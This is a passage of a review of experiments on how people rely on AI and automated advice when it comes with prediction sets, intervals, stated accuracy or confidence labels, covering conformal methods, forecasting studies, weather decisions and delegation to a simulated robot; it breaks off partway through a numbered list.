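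### Harm to people who would have been right alone

A strict system can raise average accuracy and still turn some right answers into wrong ones. Suppose 100 people each label one image and 76 would be right alone. If the sets help 13 others find the right answer but exclude it for 4 of the 76, accuracy rises to 85%. Those four errors are examples of what Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call counterfactual harm, in which a person who was right alone would have been wrong with the system.

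If people never do worse with a smaller set that contains the right label, harm occurs exactly when the person is right alone and the set excludes that answer. A developer can then estimate it from a record of people's unaided answers, before anyone uses the system. With n recorded cases, k of which a given set rule would have harmed, the method accepts the rule if

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ the chosen cap on harm.

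With 120 recorded cases, the rule may harm at most five of them under a cap of 5% and none under a cap of 1%. Like ordinary coverage, this guarantee holds on average over cases and calibration records.

The assumption about smaller sets must hold for each individual, which no experiment can verify. An experiment can test whether it holds on average, but under that weaker assumption the record gives only a range for the harm instead of a single figure. The range is often wide because its upper end adds every case in which the person was wrong when working alone and the set contained the right answer.

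Straitouri and colleagues applied the method to existing records of people labelling distorted photographs, including the 194,407 answers from the forced-choice experiment. With all five classifiers they tried, any restriction on people's choices caused some harm. The most accurate settings caused more than 1% harm, so a developer who wanted to cap harm at 1% had to accept less accurate decisions on average.

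Handing every case to the classifier is the extreme form of this restriction, in which the set contains only the classifier's top answer. Harm is then the share of cases in which the person would have been right and the classifier is wrong. With the accuracies above, 76.0% for the person and 84.8% for the classifier, this would be 0.76 × 0.152, or about 12% of photographs, if the two made their mistakes independently. Full delegation would still be 9 points more accurate overall than the person alone. Whether the harm is acceptable depends on whether someone is responsible for each case, as a doctor is, or only for the overall accuracy.

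### Sets that a person and a model build together

A system can also start from the person's own set of answers instead of limiting them to the model's. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025), the person first proposes a set of plausible answers, and the model then removes some and adds others. The method guarantees that the final set keeps the right answer at a stated rate when the person's set contained it, and recovers it at another stated rate, usually a lower one, when the person's set missed it.

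The smallest sets that meet both guarantees use two thresholds on the model's probabilities, one for answers the person proposed and one for all other answers. A developer splits past cases by whether the person's set contained the right answer, then calibrates one threshold on each group. For example, the final set might keep an answer the person proposed if the model gives it a probability of at least 2%, but add an answer they didn't propose only if its probability is at least 30%.

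On the most distorted photographs, sets of the two most likely human answers contained the right one 80% of the time. The combined sets contained it 90% of the time and averaged 1.49 labels, while conformal sets from the model alone averaged 1.65 labels for about the same coverage. The increase to 90% matches the procedure's guarantees. If it keeps the right answer in 95% of the cases where the human set contained it and recovers it in 70% of the others, coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%.

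However, no person proposed any of these sets. Noorani and colleagues assembled them by pooling the single answers of several people, except in a medical test, where the "human" sets came from a rule-based diagnostic program, and in a test with numerical forecasts, where the researchers added noise to the true values. No one made a final decision using the combined sets, either. The results show that human answers contain information the model lacks, but not whether a shorter set with better coverage leads people to better choices.

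*Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment that did include people's decisions. Fifty people estimated how many triangles, squares or stars a cluttered picture contained. Each saw the picture for one second and gave a range of three whole numbers. An AI model that had a noisy version of the picture replied with a prediction set. The participant looked again for half a second and revised the range, the AI updated its set, and the participant gave a final range. Each participant did this 20 times, for a total of 1,000 interactions.

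People may change how they answer as they get used to the AI, which would break exchangeability. The system therefore updates its thresholds after each picture instead of relying on a fixed calibration set. It checks whether the AI's set dropped a right answer the person had proposed, and whether its last set failed to supply one the person was missing. After an error it loosens the relevant threshold, and otherwise it tightens it slightly. With step size η, the average error rate over T pictures exceeds its target by at most (1 + η)/(ηT), whatever people do. For example, with a step of 0.1 and 333 pictures, the excess is at most 3.3 percentage points. The researchers updated the thresholds on one stream of pictures from all users of a version, so the limit applies to that stream, and an individual user may see more errors.

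Participants often repeated the AI's mistakes. In the version with strict limits on dropping right answers, people whose initial range included the right number abandoned it 5.1% of the time when the AI's sets kept it and 35.3% when the AI dropped it. In a version with looser limits, people who had missed the right number recovered it 35.8% of the time when the AI supplied it and 6.4% when it didn't. These comparisons exaggerate the AI's influence if it made more mistakes on pictures that people also found hard.

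The comparison between versions is fairer because the researchers randomly assigned participants to them. People abandoned correct numbers more often in the version that allowed more answers to be dropped, and recovered more correct numbers in the version with a stricter recovery target. Each of the three versions had only about 17 of the 50 participants. No group worked alone or received just one answer from the AI, so the experiment does not show that the sets were better than simpler help. Noorani and colleagues also ran a medical version, but a language model played the doctor.

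### Does stating the guarantee matter?

The gains in these experiments come from the prediction sets, and none of the experiments isolates the effect of the coverage guarantee. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, both groups that received sets also saw the coverage rate. Comparing conformal sets with lists of three therefore doesn't test the effect of stating the rate, and comparing either group with unaided people can't separate that effect from the effect of the labels. Zhang and colleagues varied the display, and the forced-choice experiment varied whether people could overrule the set. The shape-counting experiment changed how often the AI erred, which is different from changing what people believe about its errors.

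The wording in Cresswell's trial could also have misled participants. For comments, the screen read "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of", followed by the labels. The 92% is an average across comments, but this wording invites people to read it as the chance for the comment on the screen. A participant who took it literally could have trusted some sets too much, such as the large ones, for which the researchers warn that coverage may be lower. Zhang and colleagues say it is unclear whether people misread coverage guarantees in the ways they misread confidence intervals.

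A brief search found no experiment that varies only whether participants are told the guarantee. Such an experiment would show all participants the same cases and prediction sets but tell only some of them the coverage rate. It would withhold the correct answers until the end so that nobody could learn the rate from experience. Two more groups could see sets with a lower coverage rate, with only one group told the true rate.

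The strategies that Hullman and colleagues describe lead to different predictions. People who use the stated rate to judge how likely the answer is to lie outside the set should overrule the set less often when the rate is 99% than when it is 80%, while people who treat the set as a shortlist would behave the same with either rate, or with none. To study delegation, the experimenters would also have to hide the AI's output for the case and let participants choose whether to delegate the task or do it themselves, with a set of likely outcomes as their only forecast.

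## Experiments with intervals around numerical advice

When advice is a number, experimenters can isolate the effect of an interval by giving everyone the same best guess and adding the interval for only some people. In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice...*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) report twelve such studies with 17,615 participants in all. Like the experiments with prediction sets, these studies concern advice that people see before deciding.

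### Twelve studies with and without an interval

Participants first made their own forecasts, usually of scores or hits in upcoming basketball, baseball or American football games. They then saw a forecast from a statistical model or, in two studies, a human adviser. In one football study, everyone read the model's best prediction, such as 45 points in total, and half also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most studies, participants chose for each game whether to submit their own forecast or the model's, and accurate submissions earned a bonus.

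In two studies, participants revised their forecasts instead. Gaertig and Simmons measured these revisions by the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of the original distance:

weight of advice = (final forecast − first forecast) / (advice − first forecast)

Someone who first estimates 40, sees advice of 50 and revises to 43 gives the advice a weight of 0.3. In the table, an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from having no interval.

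| Task | People | Stated level | Followed without interval | Followed with interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | 381 | 75% | 32.3% | 35.4% |
| Basketball | 377 | 90% | 18.7% | 25.0%* |
| Basketball, one choice for all games | 376 | 90% | 10.4% | 17.5%* |
| Baseball | 1,076 | 90% | 50.6% | 49.6% |
| Baseball | 1,222 | 90% | 39.6% | 40.5% |
| Baseball, random advice | 1,233 | 90% | 31.1% | 35.4%* |
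| Baseball, good or random advice | 1,205 | 90% | 30.1% | 32.4% |
| Football | 1,156 | 75% | 35.3% | 39.1%* |
| Football | 3,842 | 75% | 30.4% | 33.1%* |
| Football, weight of advice | 1,166 | 75% | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Covid-19 deaths, weight of advice | 3,622 | 95% | 0.48 | 0.52* |
| Other people's survey answers | 1,959 | 75% or 95% | 34.8% | 40.6%* or 40.8%* |

People followed the advice more when it came with an interval in eleven of the twelve studies, and the difference was significant in seven. In the sports studies, the typical increase was about 3 percentage points. The exception was the first baseball study, which found a 1-point drop that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Participants in that study had no information about how many hits are normal in a game, and many made extreme forecasts.

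In the study closest to delegation, people made a single choice about whether to hand all their basketball games to the model. The interval raised the share who did so from 10.4% to 17.5%. But participants had already seen the model's forecasts next to their own, and with 376 people the result was barely significant (p = 0.048).

### An unsure adviser and a stated range

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports eleven studies with 4,806 participants. People rated advisers who said they were "not sure" below confident ones, but they did not mark down advisers who gave a range, a numerical probability or a statement that one event was "more likely" than another. When choosing directly between two advisers, they more often picked the one whose advice was uncertain. These findings cast doubt on some earlier research, which suggested that intervals would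 put people off because people often take confidence as a sign of knowledge.

Intervals may make an adviser seem more accurate. In the survey study, participants rated each forecast's accuracy on a nine-point scale before choosing. The adviser's average rating was 5.37 without an interval, 5.67 with a 75% interval and 5.77 with a 95% interval, although the best guesses were identical. Participants' ratings of their own forecasts did not change. When Gaertig and Simmons adjusted for the ratings of the adviser, the interval's effect on choices shrank from about 6 percentage points to 2. This suggests that perceived accuracy explains much of the effect, though the analysis is correlational.

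The stated confidence levels in that study were far too high. The adviser's best guess was exactly right for a fifth of the questions, off by 5 for two fifths and off by 11 for the rest. The 75% intervals extended 5 or 6 either way and the 95% intervals 7 to 10, so both kinds contained the true answer only about 60% of the time. Participants could not have noticed this because they got no feedback.

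In these studies, relying more on the advice was usually an improvement. When the sports forecasts were genuine, they were more accurate on average than the participants' own, yet people mostly submitted their own. In the baseball study with random advice, participants' own forecasts were better than the adviser's, but the interval still raised the share of choices that followed the adviser by 4 percentage points.

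In another baseball study, some people got good advice and others got random advice. Those given good advice chose it about 8 percentage points more often, so participants had some ability to tell good advice from random advice. Adding an interval increased reliance on both kinds by almost the same amount (p = 0.97 for a difference), so it did not make people more selective.

### When the interval excludes a person's own guess

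People can also use an interval to check their own forecast. In the Covid-19 study, people whose first forecast lay outside the interval gave the advice a weight of 0.56 if they saw the interval and 0.49 if they did not. Among people whose first forecast lay inside it, seeing the interval lowered the weight from 0.43 to 0.37. Gaertig and Simmons found that seeing the interval significantly increased the weight for outside forecasts in eight of the eleven studies that allowed this comparison. They had not planned the analysis in advance.

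A person's forecast that falls outside a trustworthy 90% interval is probably poor, so switching to the advice is reasonable. With the random baseball adviser, falling outside the interval was much weaker evidence of a mistake, but people still followed the adviser in 58.8% of these cases when they saw the interval, compared with 45.8% when they did not.

Intervals carry a different risk for participants whose own forecasts fall inside them. In the review *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, Teigen (2022) notes that people often seem to think all values in a range are equally likely. The football forecast was 45 points, with a 75% interval from 30 to 60. If errors follow a bell curve, a total of 58 is about 40% less likely than a total of 45. A participant who had guessed 58 and thought every total in the interval was equally likely would see no reason to change.

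Someone delegating a report has no draft of their own to compare, but they may have a rough idea of how long correcting it will take. If they expected 45 minutes and then see an interval of 8 to 32 minutes, they can similarly check their estimate against the interval. These studies do not test whether users would respond as the participants did.

### Intervals and algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion is people's tendency to use an algorithm's advice less than a human's, even when the algorithm does better. In ten of the twelve studies by Gaertig and Simmons, the advice came from a statistical model, so intervals can increase reliance on algorithms too. But no study randomly varied whether the adviser was a person or a model, so the results cannot show whether intervals reduce algorithm aversion.

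Intervals might lose their appeal once people see outcomes fall outside them. Dietvorst and colleagues had found that people become less willing to use a statistical model after seeing it make mistakes. So in three of their baseball studies, Gaertig and Simmons first showed some participants 15 past forecasts next to the actual results. Seeing these reduced reliance by 4 to 5 percentage points in two studies, but raised it by 9 points in the study where people had no other information about how many hits were normal. It did not detectably change the effect of the interval in any of the three.

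*Advice Design to Increase the Use of Advice with an Interval* compares advice from different sources, given in a format such as "60.0 ± 2.0%". In two experiments with 200 people, the source affected how much people used the advice, mainly by changing whether they ignored it. An interval alone therefore does not remove algorithm aversion. The researchers then adapted the presentation to the distance between the advice and each person's first judgement, which eliminated the difference between sources in another experiment with 100 people.

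That design is meant to make people use advice more, so it may also make them more likely to follow bad advice. If a developer moved the interval itself towards the user's guess, the calibration would no longer support the stated coverage guarantee.

### How much the width should matter

A simple benchmark shows what appropriate reliance on an estimate would look like. Suppose that a person's estimate and the advice have independent errors that average zero, with standard deviations σ_own and σ_advice. The most accurate weighted average gives the advice the weight

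w = σ_own² / (σ_own² + σ_advice²)

If someone's rent estimates have a standard deviation of $250, they should give 91% weight to advice with a standard deviation of $80, but only 50% to advice with a standard deviation of $250. A sensible reader therefore relies more on advice with a narrow interval than on advice with a wide one.

In *When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (2020), McGrath, Mehta and colleagues asked 95 people, mostly students and researchers familiar with probability, to estimate monthly rents for flats in Cambridge, Massachusetts. After three practice flats, participants estimated seven more and revised each estimate after seeing a model's prediction. One group saw only the prediction, while four others also saw a curve of possible rents, which was a narrow bell, a wide bell, a lopsided curve or a curve with two peaks.

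People who saw no curve ended up furthest from the model's predictions, and those who saw the narrow bell ended up closest. People who saw the two-peaked curve ended up at least as close as those who saw none, although that curve gave the model's prediction very little probability. McGrath and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty persuades people whatever the curve's shape or width. The evidence is weak, since each group had only about 19 people and the overall difference between groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

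The experiment also cannot show whether the extra reliance was appropriate, because the researchers drew the curves by hand and treated the model's prediction as the true rent when awarding bonuses. Moving towards the model was therefore always right, even when the curve gave people good reason to hesitate.

*Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) found a much clearer effect of interval width. In its first experiment, 80 people each estimated the prices of 12 houses, then saw an AI system's price range and could revise their estimates. The ranges extended between 3% and 90% either side of the midpoint. They did not include a best guess, so the researchers measured how far people moved their estimates towards the midpoint.

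When the first estimate lay outside the range, the fitted model implies a weight of about 0.8 for a range of 10% either way, and between 0.4 and 0.6 for a range of 90% either way. When the first estimate lay inside the range, the weight was only about 0.3 and the width made little difference.

Relying less on wide ranges made sense here, because the researchers set the middle of each range off from the true price by three quarters of the stated uncertainty. The middle was therefore off by 7.5% for a range of 10% either way, and by 60% for a range of 80% either way. Someone whose own estimates were typically off by 30% would do better to follow the middle for ranges up to about 40% either way, and to trust themselves beyond that. Holstein and colleagues did not test whether participants came close to this strategy, and they list the lack of any measure of appropriate reliance as a limitation.

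The experiments may disagree because each participant in the rent experiment saw only one type of curve, while each participant in the house-price experiment saw many different interval widths. It is hard to judge whether an interval is wide without others to compare it with.

### Chance and lack of knowledge

An interval can be wide for two reasons. Outcomes may vary by chance even between similar cases, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty, or the model may have data on too few similar cases, which they call epistemic uncertainty. In the report example, correction times may differ widely between nearly identical briefs, or the log may contain hardly any briefs like the new one. Adding more briefs to the log reduces only the epistemic uncertainty.

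Whether uncertainty comes from chance or from gaps in the model's data should affect how much people rely on its advice about an estimate. Chance variation makes the person's own estimate less accurate too, so it is a poor reason to prefer that estimate. A gap in the data is a better reason, because the person may have the missing information. Chance does matter when people decide whether to delegate a task, because they may be able to do it themselves in a fairly predictable time.

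Holstein and colleagues told half the people in their first experiment that the ranges reflected "data uncertainty" and the other half that they reflected "knowledge uncertainty". Both groups had a tutorial and had to pass a comprehension test. Which explanation people received made no significant difference to their reliance. As the ranges widened, reliance fell somewhat faster among people told that the model lacked knowledge, but this could be chance (p = 0.08).

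In a second experiment, another 80 people estimated 16 prices each. Everyone saw a range, and half also saw a rating, from "very low" to "very high", for each of two sources of uncertainty. The ratings did not significantly change average reliance. The mean weight was 0.45 with the ratings and 0.48 with the range alone. Among people who saw the ratings, the mean weight fell from 0.88 when both ratings were very low to 0.18 when both were very high. The median when both were very high was zero, so at least half of those responses ignored the AI.

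People also rejected advice outright more often when they saw a high rating for one source of uncertainty than when they saw only the range. The difference was significant for chance (p = 0.026) and narrowly missed significance for lack of knowledge (p = 0.053). Holstein and colleagues suggest that people were evaluating the advice more critically. That may be true, but rejecting advice because of chance variation would often be a mistake, for the reason above.

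### Accuracy with an AI system's uncertainty

In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) measured whether people decide better, as well as whether they follow the advice. They had 445 people each make 40 judgements between two outcomes, such as whether a student would pass or fail. The cases came from datasets about students, borrowers and census respondents. One group worked alone, another saw an AI system's prediction, and a third saw both the prediction and a display of its uncertainty.

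Showing people the prediction made them much more accurate. Adding the uncertainty display improved accuracy further, by about a quarter as much (p = 0.049). People who saw the uncertainty display were also better at judging when they were right, and they took no longer to decide.

A second experiment with 600 people compared a single probability with a spread of probabilities, each drawn either as a needle on a dial or as dots. Neither the spread nor the style of drawing affected accuracy. This fits the theory that, in tasks with two outcomes, someone who wants the lowest expected loss needs only the probability of success, so a range around it would not help them decide.

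The displays may have been better than those users would get in practice. Marusich and colleagues used the true answers to check that the uncertainty figures separated the AI's correct predictions from its mistakes. They warn that using their method without those answers would be reckless.

Hardly anyone did better than the AI system alone. In the first experiment, 2 of the 150 people who saw only predictions beat it, as did 7 of the 148 who also saw the uncertainty. In the second experiment, 34 of 600 people beat it. About 95% of the people who saw the AI's uncertainty would therefore have been at least as accurate if they had delegated every case. They had no information that the AI lacked, so they had little chance of correcting it.

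The accuracy figures do not show why the uncertainty display helped. People may have followed the AI more often overall, which would reduce what Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, or they may have become better at spotting its mistakes, which would reduce discrimination loss. The number of people who beat the AI rose from 2 to 7, which may reflect better discrimination, but the counts are too small to be sure.

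### Deciding whether to prepare for frost

Weather experiments resemble delegation more closely in one respect, although they involve no AI assistant. Participants either pay a known cost for a precaution, which is like doing a task oneself, or accept a gamble whose outcome nobody can check beforehand, which is like delegating.

In Joslyn and LeClerc's *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012), participants decided whether to salt roads before a cold night. Salting cost part of a virtual budget, and participants paid a penalty if they left the roads untreated and the night was freezing. People who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than people who saw only a predicted temperature.

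*The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* explains why this result was in doubt. People should take precautions against a costly enough disaster even if it is unlikely, but some forecasters feared that stating a low probability would discourage them from doing so. The paper describes three experiments in which participants made road-salting decisions over 120 trials.

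Padilla, Powell and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, adapted the task to test how precisely people respond to the spread of a forecast. Participants managed an aid budget for alpaca farmers in Peru. Sending blankets cost $1,000 a night, and failing to send them on a night at or below 32°F (0°C) cost $6,000, so sending them was worthwhile when the chance of freezing exceeded one in six. Participants received a small bonus in real money for what was left in the budget.

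This decision requires more than a predicted temperature. If the forecast is 34°F and its errors follow a bell curve, the best choice depends on the standard deviation of those errors.

| Standard deviation | Chance of freezing | Expected loss without blankets | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1°F | 2.3% | $137 | Withhold |
| 2°F | 15.9% | $952 | Withhold, narrowly |
| 3°F | 25.2% | $1,515 | Send |

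Padilla and colleagues displayed each forecast as a pile of dots, each representing an equal share of the probability. In the second of two experiments, 90 people saw forecasts with all three spreads. As the spread increased, they correctly sent blankets at higher predicted temperatures, but with the widest spread and no other information, they still took somewhat more risk than was optimal. This is good evidence of appropriate reliance, because the best choice was known and changed with the spread, and people moved towards it.

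In both experiments, the forecasts also came with a statement that the forecaster had high, medium or low confidence. In the first, another 90 people saw forecasts that all had the same spread. They became more cautious as the stated confidence fell, and at low confidence they were more cautious than the costs and the displayed distribution justified. In the second, the spread affected decisions more than the stated confidence did. But stated confidence affected participants' trust ratings while spread had almost no effect on them, so measuring trust alone would have missed the main influence on decisions.

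Individual responses varied a lot around the averages. In the second experiment, between 32% and 41% of participants, depending on the spread, took more risk when told the forecaster had low confidence than when given no confidence rating. Padilla and colleagues could not tell whether these people misunderstood the rating, ignored it or found the task overwhelming.

Several other experiments found that uncertainty information improved decisions. In Marimo, Kaplan and colleagues' *Communication of uncertainty in weather forecasts* (2012), University of Exeter students won money for picking the most probable temperature outcome up to five days ahead. Those who saw uncertainty information chose better on average and answered faster from a graph than from a table. McGrath and colleagues describe an earlier road-salting game in which error bars raised profits, but adding explicit probabilities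 did not raise them further. They also cite a farming game in which people earned most with a display simpler than the full distribution.

In all of these weather tasks, people had clear payoffs and little private knowledge to weigh against the forecast. Someone deciding whether to delegate a report often has to estimate how much effort it would take and how much harm a bad draft would do, so they may find it harder to choose well with the same kind of interval.

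### Whether people heed the stated level

A coverage guarantee combines a range with a rate, and a reader could respond to the range while ignoring the rate. Teigen describes a study that gives some cause for concern, though it tested people who produce intervals rather than people who read them. Software developers estimated how long various tasks would take, and their intervals were equally wide whether the researchers asked for 90%, 75% or 50% confidence. Those intervals can't have had the right coverage at all three levels. With bell-shaped errors, a 90% interval should be about 2.4 times as wide as a 50% interval.

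This does not undermine conformal intervals, because a calibration set, rather than anyone's intuition, determines their width. It also does not show that the developers would ignore a "90%" printed beside someone else's interval, since people need a good sense of their own errors to produce an interval but not to read one.

It does suggest that people have little sense of how an interval's width depends on its confidence level. In the report example, a forecast of 20 minutes with a 90% interval of 8 to 32 would have a 50% interval of about 15 to 25 if its errors followed a bell curve. A reader who ignored the percentages would think the second interval came from a more predictable assistant. A cautious user who could write the report in 30 minutes, and who looked only at the longest time in the interval, would delegate after seeing the second interval but not the first.

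Teigen's review contains some direct evidence about readers. People find narrow ranges more informative, and less numerate people tend to associate narrow ranges with a high probability of being right. Readers thought wide climate projections conveyed more uncertainty, yet most also judged them more certain to be correct. Once people know the outcome, they usually count a forecast as correct if the outcome falls anywhere in the range, even on its edge, regardless of the stated confidence level.

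In the survey study by Gaertig and Simmons, people followed advice equally often with 75% and 95% intervals. This seems to support the same conclusion, but the 95% intervals were also wider, by roughly the amount expected if both described the same forecast. The result could therefore have come from readers who understood the intervals perfectly or from readers who ignored both the rate and the width.

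A fairer test would keep the range fixed and change only the coverage rate. The first alpaca experiment came close. It showed people the same distributions with different levels of forecaster confidence, and they adjusted their decisions. However, the confidence levels were given in words, the instructions drew attention to them, and every participant saw all three. People using an assistant that shows "90%" beside every forecast would have no other level to compare it with.

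## Experiments with stated reliability and with handing over a task

A coverage rate such as 90% is the same for every task, so people can use it to judge how far to trust the forecasts in general, but not to choose which tasks to keep for themselves. Interval widths can help with that choice because they can vary between tasks. Researchers have tested similar information in experiments on automation, mostly without conformal methods. Some told participants how often a system is right overall, and others showed them its confidence in each case. In a smaller group of experiments, participants could hand over a task before seeing any output.

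### Telling people how accurate an AI is

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, asked 545 people to spot liars in transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, an American game show from the 1950s. Three contestants claim to be the same person, and only the real one has to answer truthfully. Each participant read five transcripts and picked a contestant in each. They then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. Participants earned $3 if their final guess was right on one transcript drawn at random.

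The guesses came from GPT-4, which had picked the right contestant in 56% of 132 transcripts. The researchers sorted some of these transcripts into groups of five in which the AI was right once, twice or three times. About half the participants learned the AI's accuracy (20%, 40% or 60%) before deciding whether to switch. The others knew only that an AI had made the guesses. In the table, a switch means that a participant replaced their own guess with a different one from the AI.

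| AI's accuracy | Switches, accuracy hidden | Switches, accuracy disclosed | Final accuracy, hidden | Final accuracy, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | 26% | 25% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | 38% | 44% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | 48% | 46% |

People who didn't know the AI's accuracy switched about equally often in all three groups. When asked afterwards, they typically thought it had been right on three of the five transcripts, or 60%. This explains why disclosure reduced switching at 20% and 40% but made no clear difference at 60%, where the figure matched what people already expected. If the same holds for coverage rates, a stated 90% would raise reliance among people who had expected a lower rate and reduce it among people who had expected a higher one.

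Disclosing the AI's accuracy had less effect on people's own accuracy than on switching. It clearly helped when the AI was 40% accurate, raising final accuracy by 6 percentage points. Bhattacharya and colleagues stress that when the AI was 20% accurate, people who didn't know this ended up 5 points below their own first guesses, while informed people did no worse than theirs. But the informed group's first guesses were less accurate, at about 25% against 31%, and both groups finished at almost the same level.

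The disclosed figure was the AI's actual score on the five transcripts in front of the participant, so it was more certain than any coverage guarantee, which describes an average over future tasks. But participants could not tell from a single figure which of the five guesses to accept.

### Two aids with the same accuracy

An overall accuracy figure also doesn't show what kind of mistake a system makes. In Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, 70 people looked for mines in sonar images of the seafloor, half of which contained one. An automated aid drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. The researchers varied its response bias, which is how readily it reports a target. A cautious version and a more sensitive version were both right on 83% of images. The cautious version raised false alarms on 12% of the images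 without mines and missed 22% of the mines, while the more sensitive version raised false alarms on 24% and missed 10%.

Everyone used both versions, but only one group was told beforehand which version was in use and what its false alarm rate was. The informed group trusted the aid more and was about equally ready to report a mine with either version, while uninformed people reported mines more readily when using the version that did the same. Neither having the information nor switching versions made people detectably better at telling images with mines from images without.

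Knocton and colleagues regard the informed group's steadiness as desirable, since mines were equally common throughout. But a person who made full use of the information would have trusted the cautious version of the aid more when it marked a mine, and the sensitive version more when it marked nothing. When the cautious version marked a mine, it was right in 39 of 45 cases (87%), compared with 45 of 57 (79%) for the sensitive version. When they marked nothing, the cautious version was right in 80% of cases and the sensitive version in 88%.

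Forecasts of an assistant's success have the same problem, since the set {success} can be right less often than the overall coverage rate suggests.

The instructions may have made the result less clear. Informed participants were told that 24% or 12% of trials would be false alarms, twice the true rates of 12% and 6%, because the stated figures were shares of the images without mines. Participants also had little to gain from the aid after some practice, when people working alone were right on 84% of images, compared with 81% and 82% for those with help.

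### Confidence that changes from case to case

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, found no added benefit over an overall figure from case-by-case confidence, even though case-by-case confidence can separate good advice from bad. In their experiment, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, weighing travel time, fuel use and the risk of detection. The students had 25 seconds per mission and an aid that recommended the right vehicle 75% of the time.

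For 67 of the students, the aid also displayed either "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". They learned in training that these labels meant the aid was right 90% and 60% of the time. Those rates were exact, since in every 100 missions the aid was right on 45 of 50 highly confident recommendations and 30 of 50 somewhat confident ones. After each mission, all the students saw whether they and the aid had been right.

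With the confidence labels, students accepted 89% of correct recommendations and rejected 72% of wrong ones, compared with 88% and 73% without them. Decision time, workload and trust did not differ significantly either.

The students did pay attention to the labels. When the label showed high confidence, they accepted more of the aid's correct recommendations (91% against 87%) but rejected fewer of its wrong ones (64% against 74%), and they decided almost two seconds faster. High confidence made them more willing to agree, and the gains and losses from this roughly cancelled out.

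Students also had very little to gain from accepting every highly confident recommendation without checking. The acceptance and rejection rates imply that students with labels were right on about 88% of the highly confident missions and 82% of the others, or 85% overall. Accepting every highly confident recommendation would have made them right on 90% of those missions, raising the overall figure by only about 1 point. They had chosen correctly about 83% of the time in practice without any aid, so they could catch many of the aid's mistakes by doing the sums themselves.

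The same labels would be more useful to someone who must delegate without checking the answer first. Suppose a student who is right 83% of the time must decide in advance which missions to delegate, knowing only how confident the aid is. Delegating every mission would lower accuracy to 75%, but delegating only the half on which the aid is highly confident would raise it to 86.5% and halve the student's work. Tatasciore and colleagues did not test this, so it is unknown whether people would divide the missions that way.

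The labels come closest to coverage within groups of tasks of any information in these advice experiments, because each rate was correct for its own group. The rates were correct because the researchers knew which recommendations were wrong and assigned the labels themselves. Real assistants' own confidence is rarely that accurate, as the software repair forecasts showed.

A display of how the aid had scored each vehicle did help the students tell good recommendations from bad ones, although it also made them more inclined to agree with the aid. A user deciding whether to delegate has no equivalent display, because the assistant hasn't done the work yet.

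### Why pilots gained from updated confidence

An older experiment with pilots had a different result. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested an aid that advised pilots about in-flight icing. Some pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while others saw a graph of its confidence that changed with the situation. Those who saw the graph made more accurate decisions and were less likely to follow bad advice. Many of them said they rejected all low-confidence advice, which was a mistake when the advice was right.

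Tatasciore and colleagues think the difference arose because "low confidence" meant different things for the two groups. The pilots' aid was right on 89% of high-confidence trials but only 25% of low-confidence ones. Because there were only two options, pilots could be right on 75% of the low-confidence trials by always rejecting the aid's advice. The students' aid was still right on 60% of low-confidence missions, so always rejecting its advice would have left them right on only 40%, and they had to judge each case instead.

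This fits the theory of forecast value, because updated confidence changed the pilots' best choice. The best response to low-confidence advice was the opposite of the best response to high-confidence advice. Likewise, interval widths will help users decide whether to delegate only if some tasks fall on each side of the user's threshold.

The explanation came after the fact, though, and the experiments differed in other ways, including the task and the participants' expertise. Workload may also matter. Tatasciore and colleagues cite experiments in which alarms with several levels of certainty did better than simple on-off alarms. Participants in those experiments were also doing a second task, so they had less opportunity to check each alarm. In other experiments, people judged whether blue or orange dots were more common, and an aid's graded certainty did not help them, whether it was given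 as a rating, a likelihood ratio or a percentage.

Fröhlich, Mirnig and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference*, describe a similarly mixed literature. In one experiment they review, reliability indicators on automatically completed forms led people to make more errors. In their own study, ten experts in digital tools for construction tried planning software with and without reliability indicators. The experts adjusted their confidence and reliance to the reliability shown, but a sample of ten provides little evidence about whether their decisions improved.

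### A robot that forecasts its own success

In all of these experiments, people saw the advice before deciding. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) studied something closer to delegation. Its 155 online participants had to get a simulated robot across a grid containing obstacles, debris and craters. At any moment, they could steer the robot themselves or let it drive. Most of the map was dark at the start, so they couldn't see what lay ahead. Debris knocked the robot off course when it was driving itself, and a crater ended the mission.

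The payment scheme gave participants reasons both to delegate and to steer by hand. Each mission began with a bonus of 5 points. Participants lost all 5 if they failed, 3 if they gave up, and 0.1 for every move they made by hand, so steering a 30-move trip used up 3 points. On such a trip, a participant who never crashed when steering would do better on average by letting the robot drive the whole way if its chance of failure was below 60%.

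Before some missions, the robot displayed a statement such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". The researchers calculated these statements in four steps.

1. They computed the robot's best route policy for the particular grid.
2. They ran 100 simulated trips with that policy. Each trip scored 100 points for reaching the goal or −100 for falling into a crater, minus 1 for every move.
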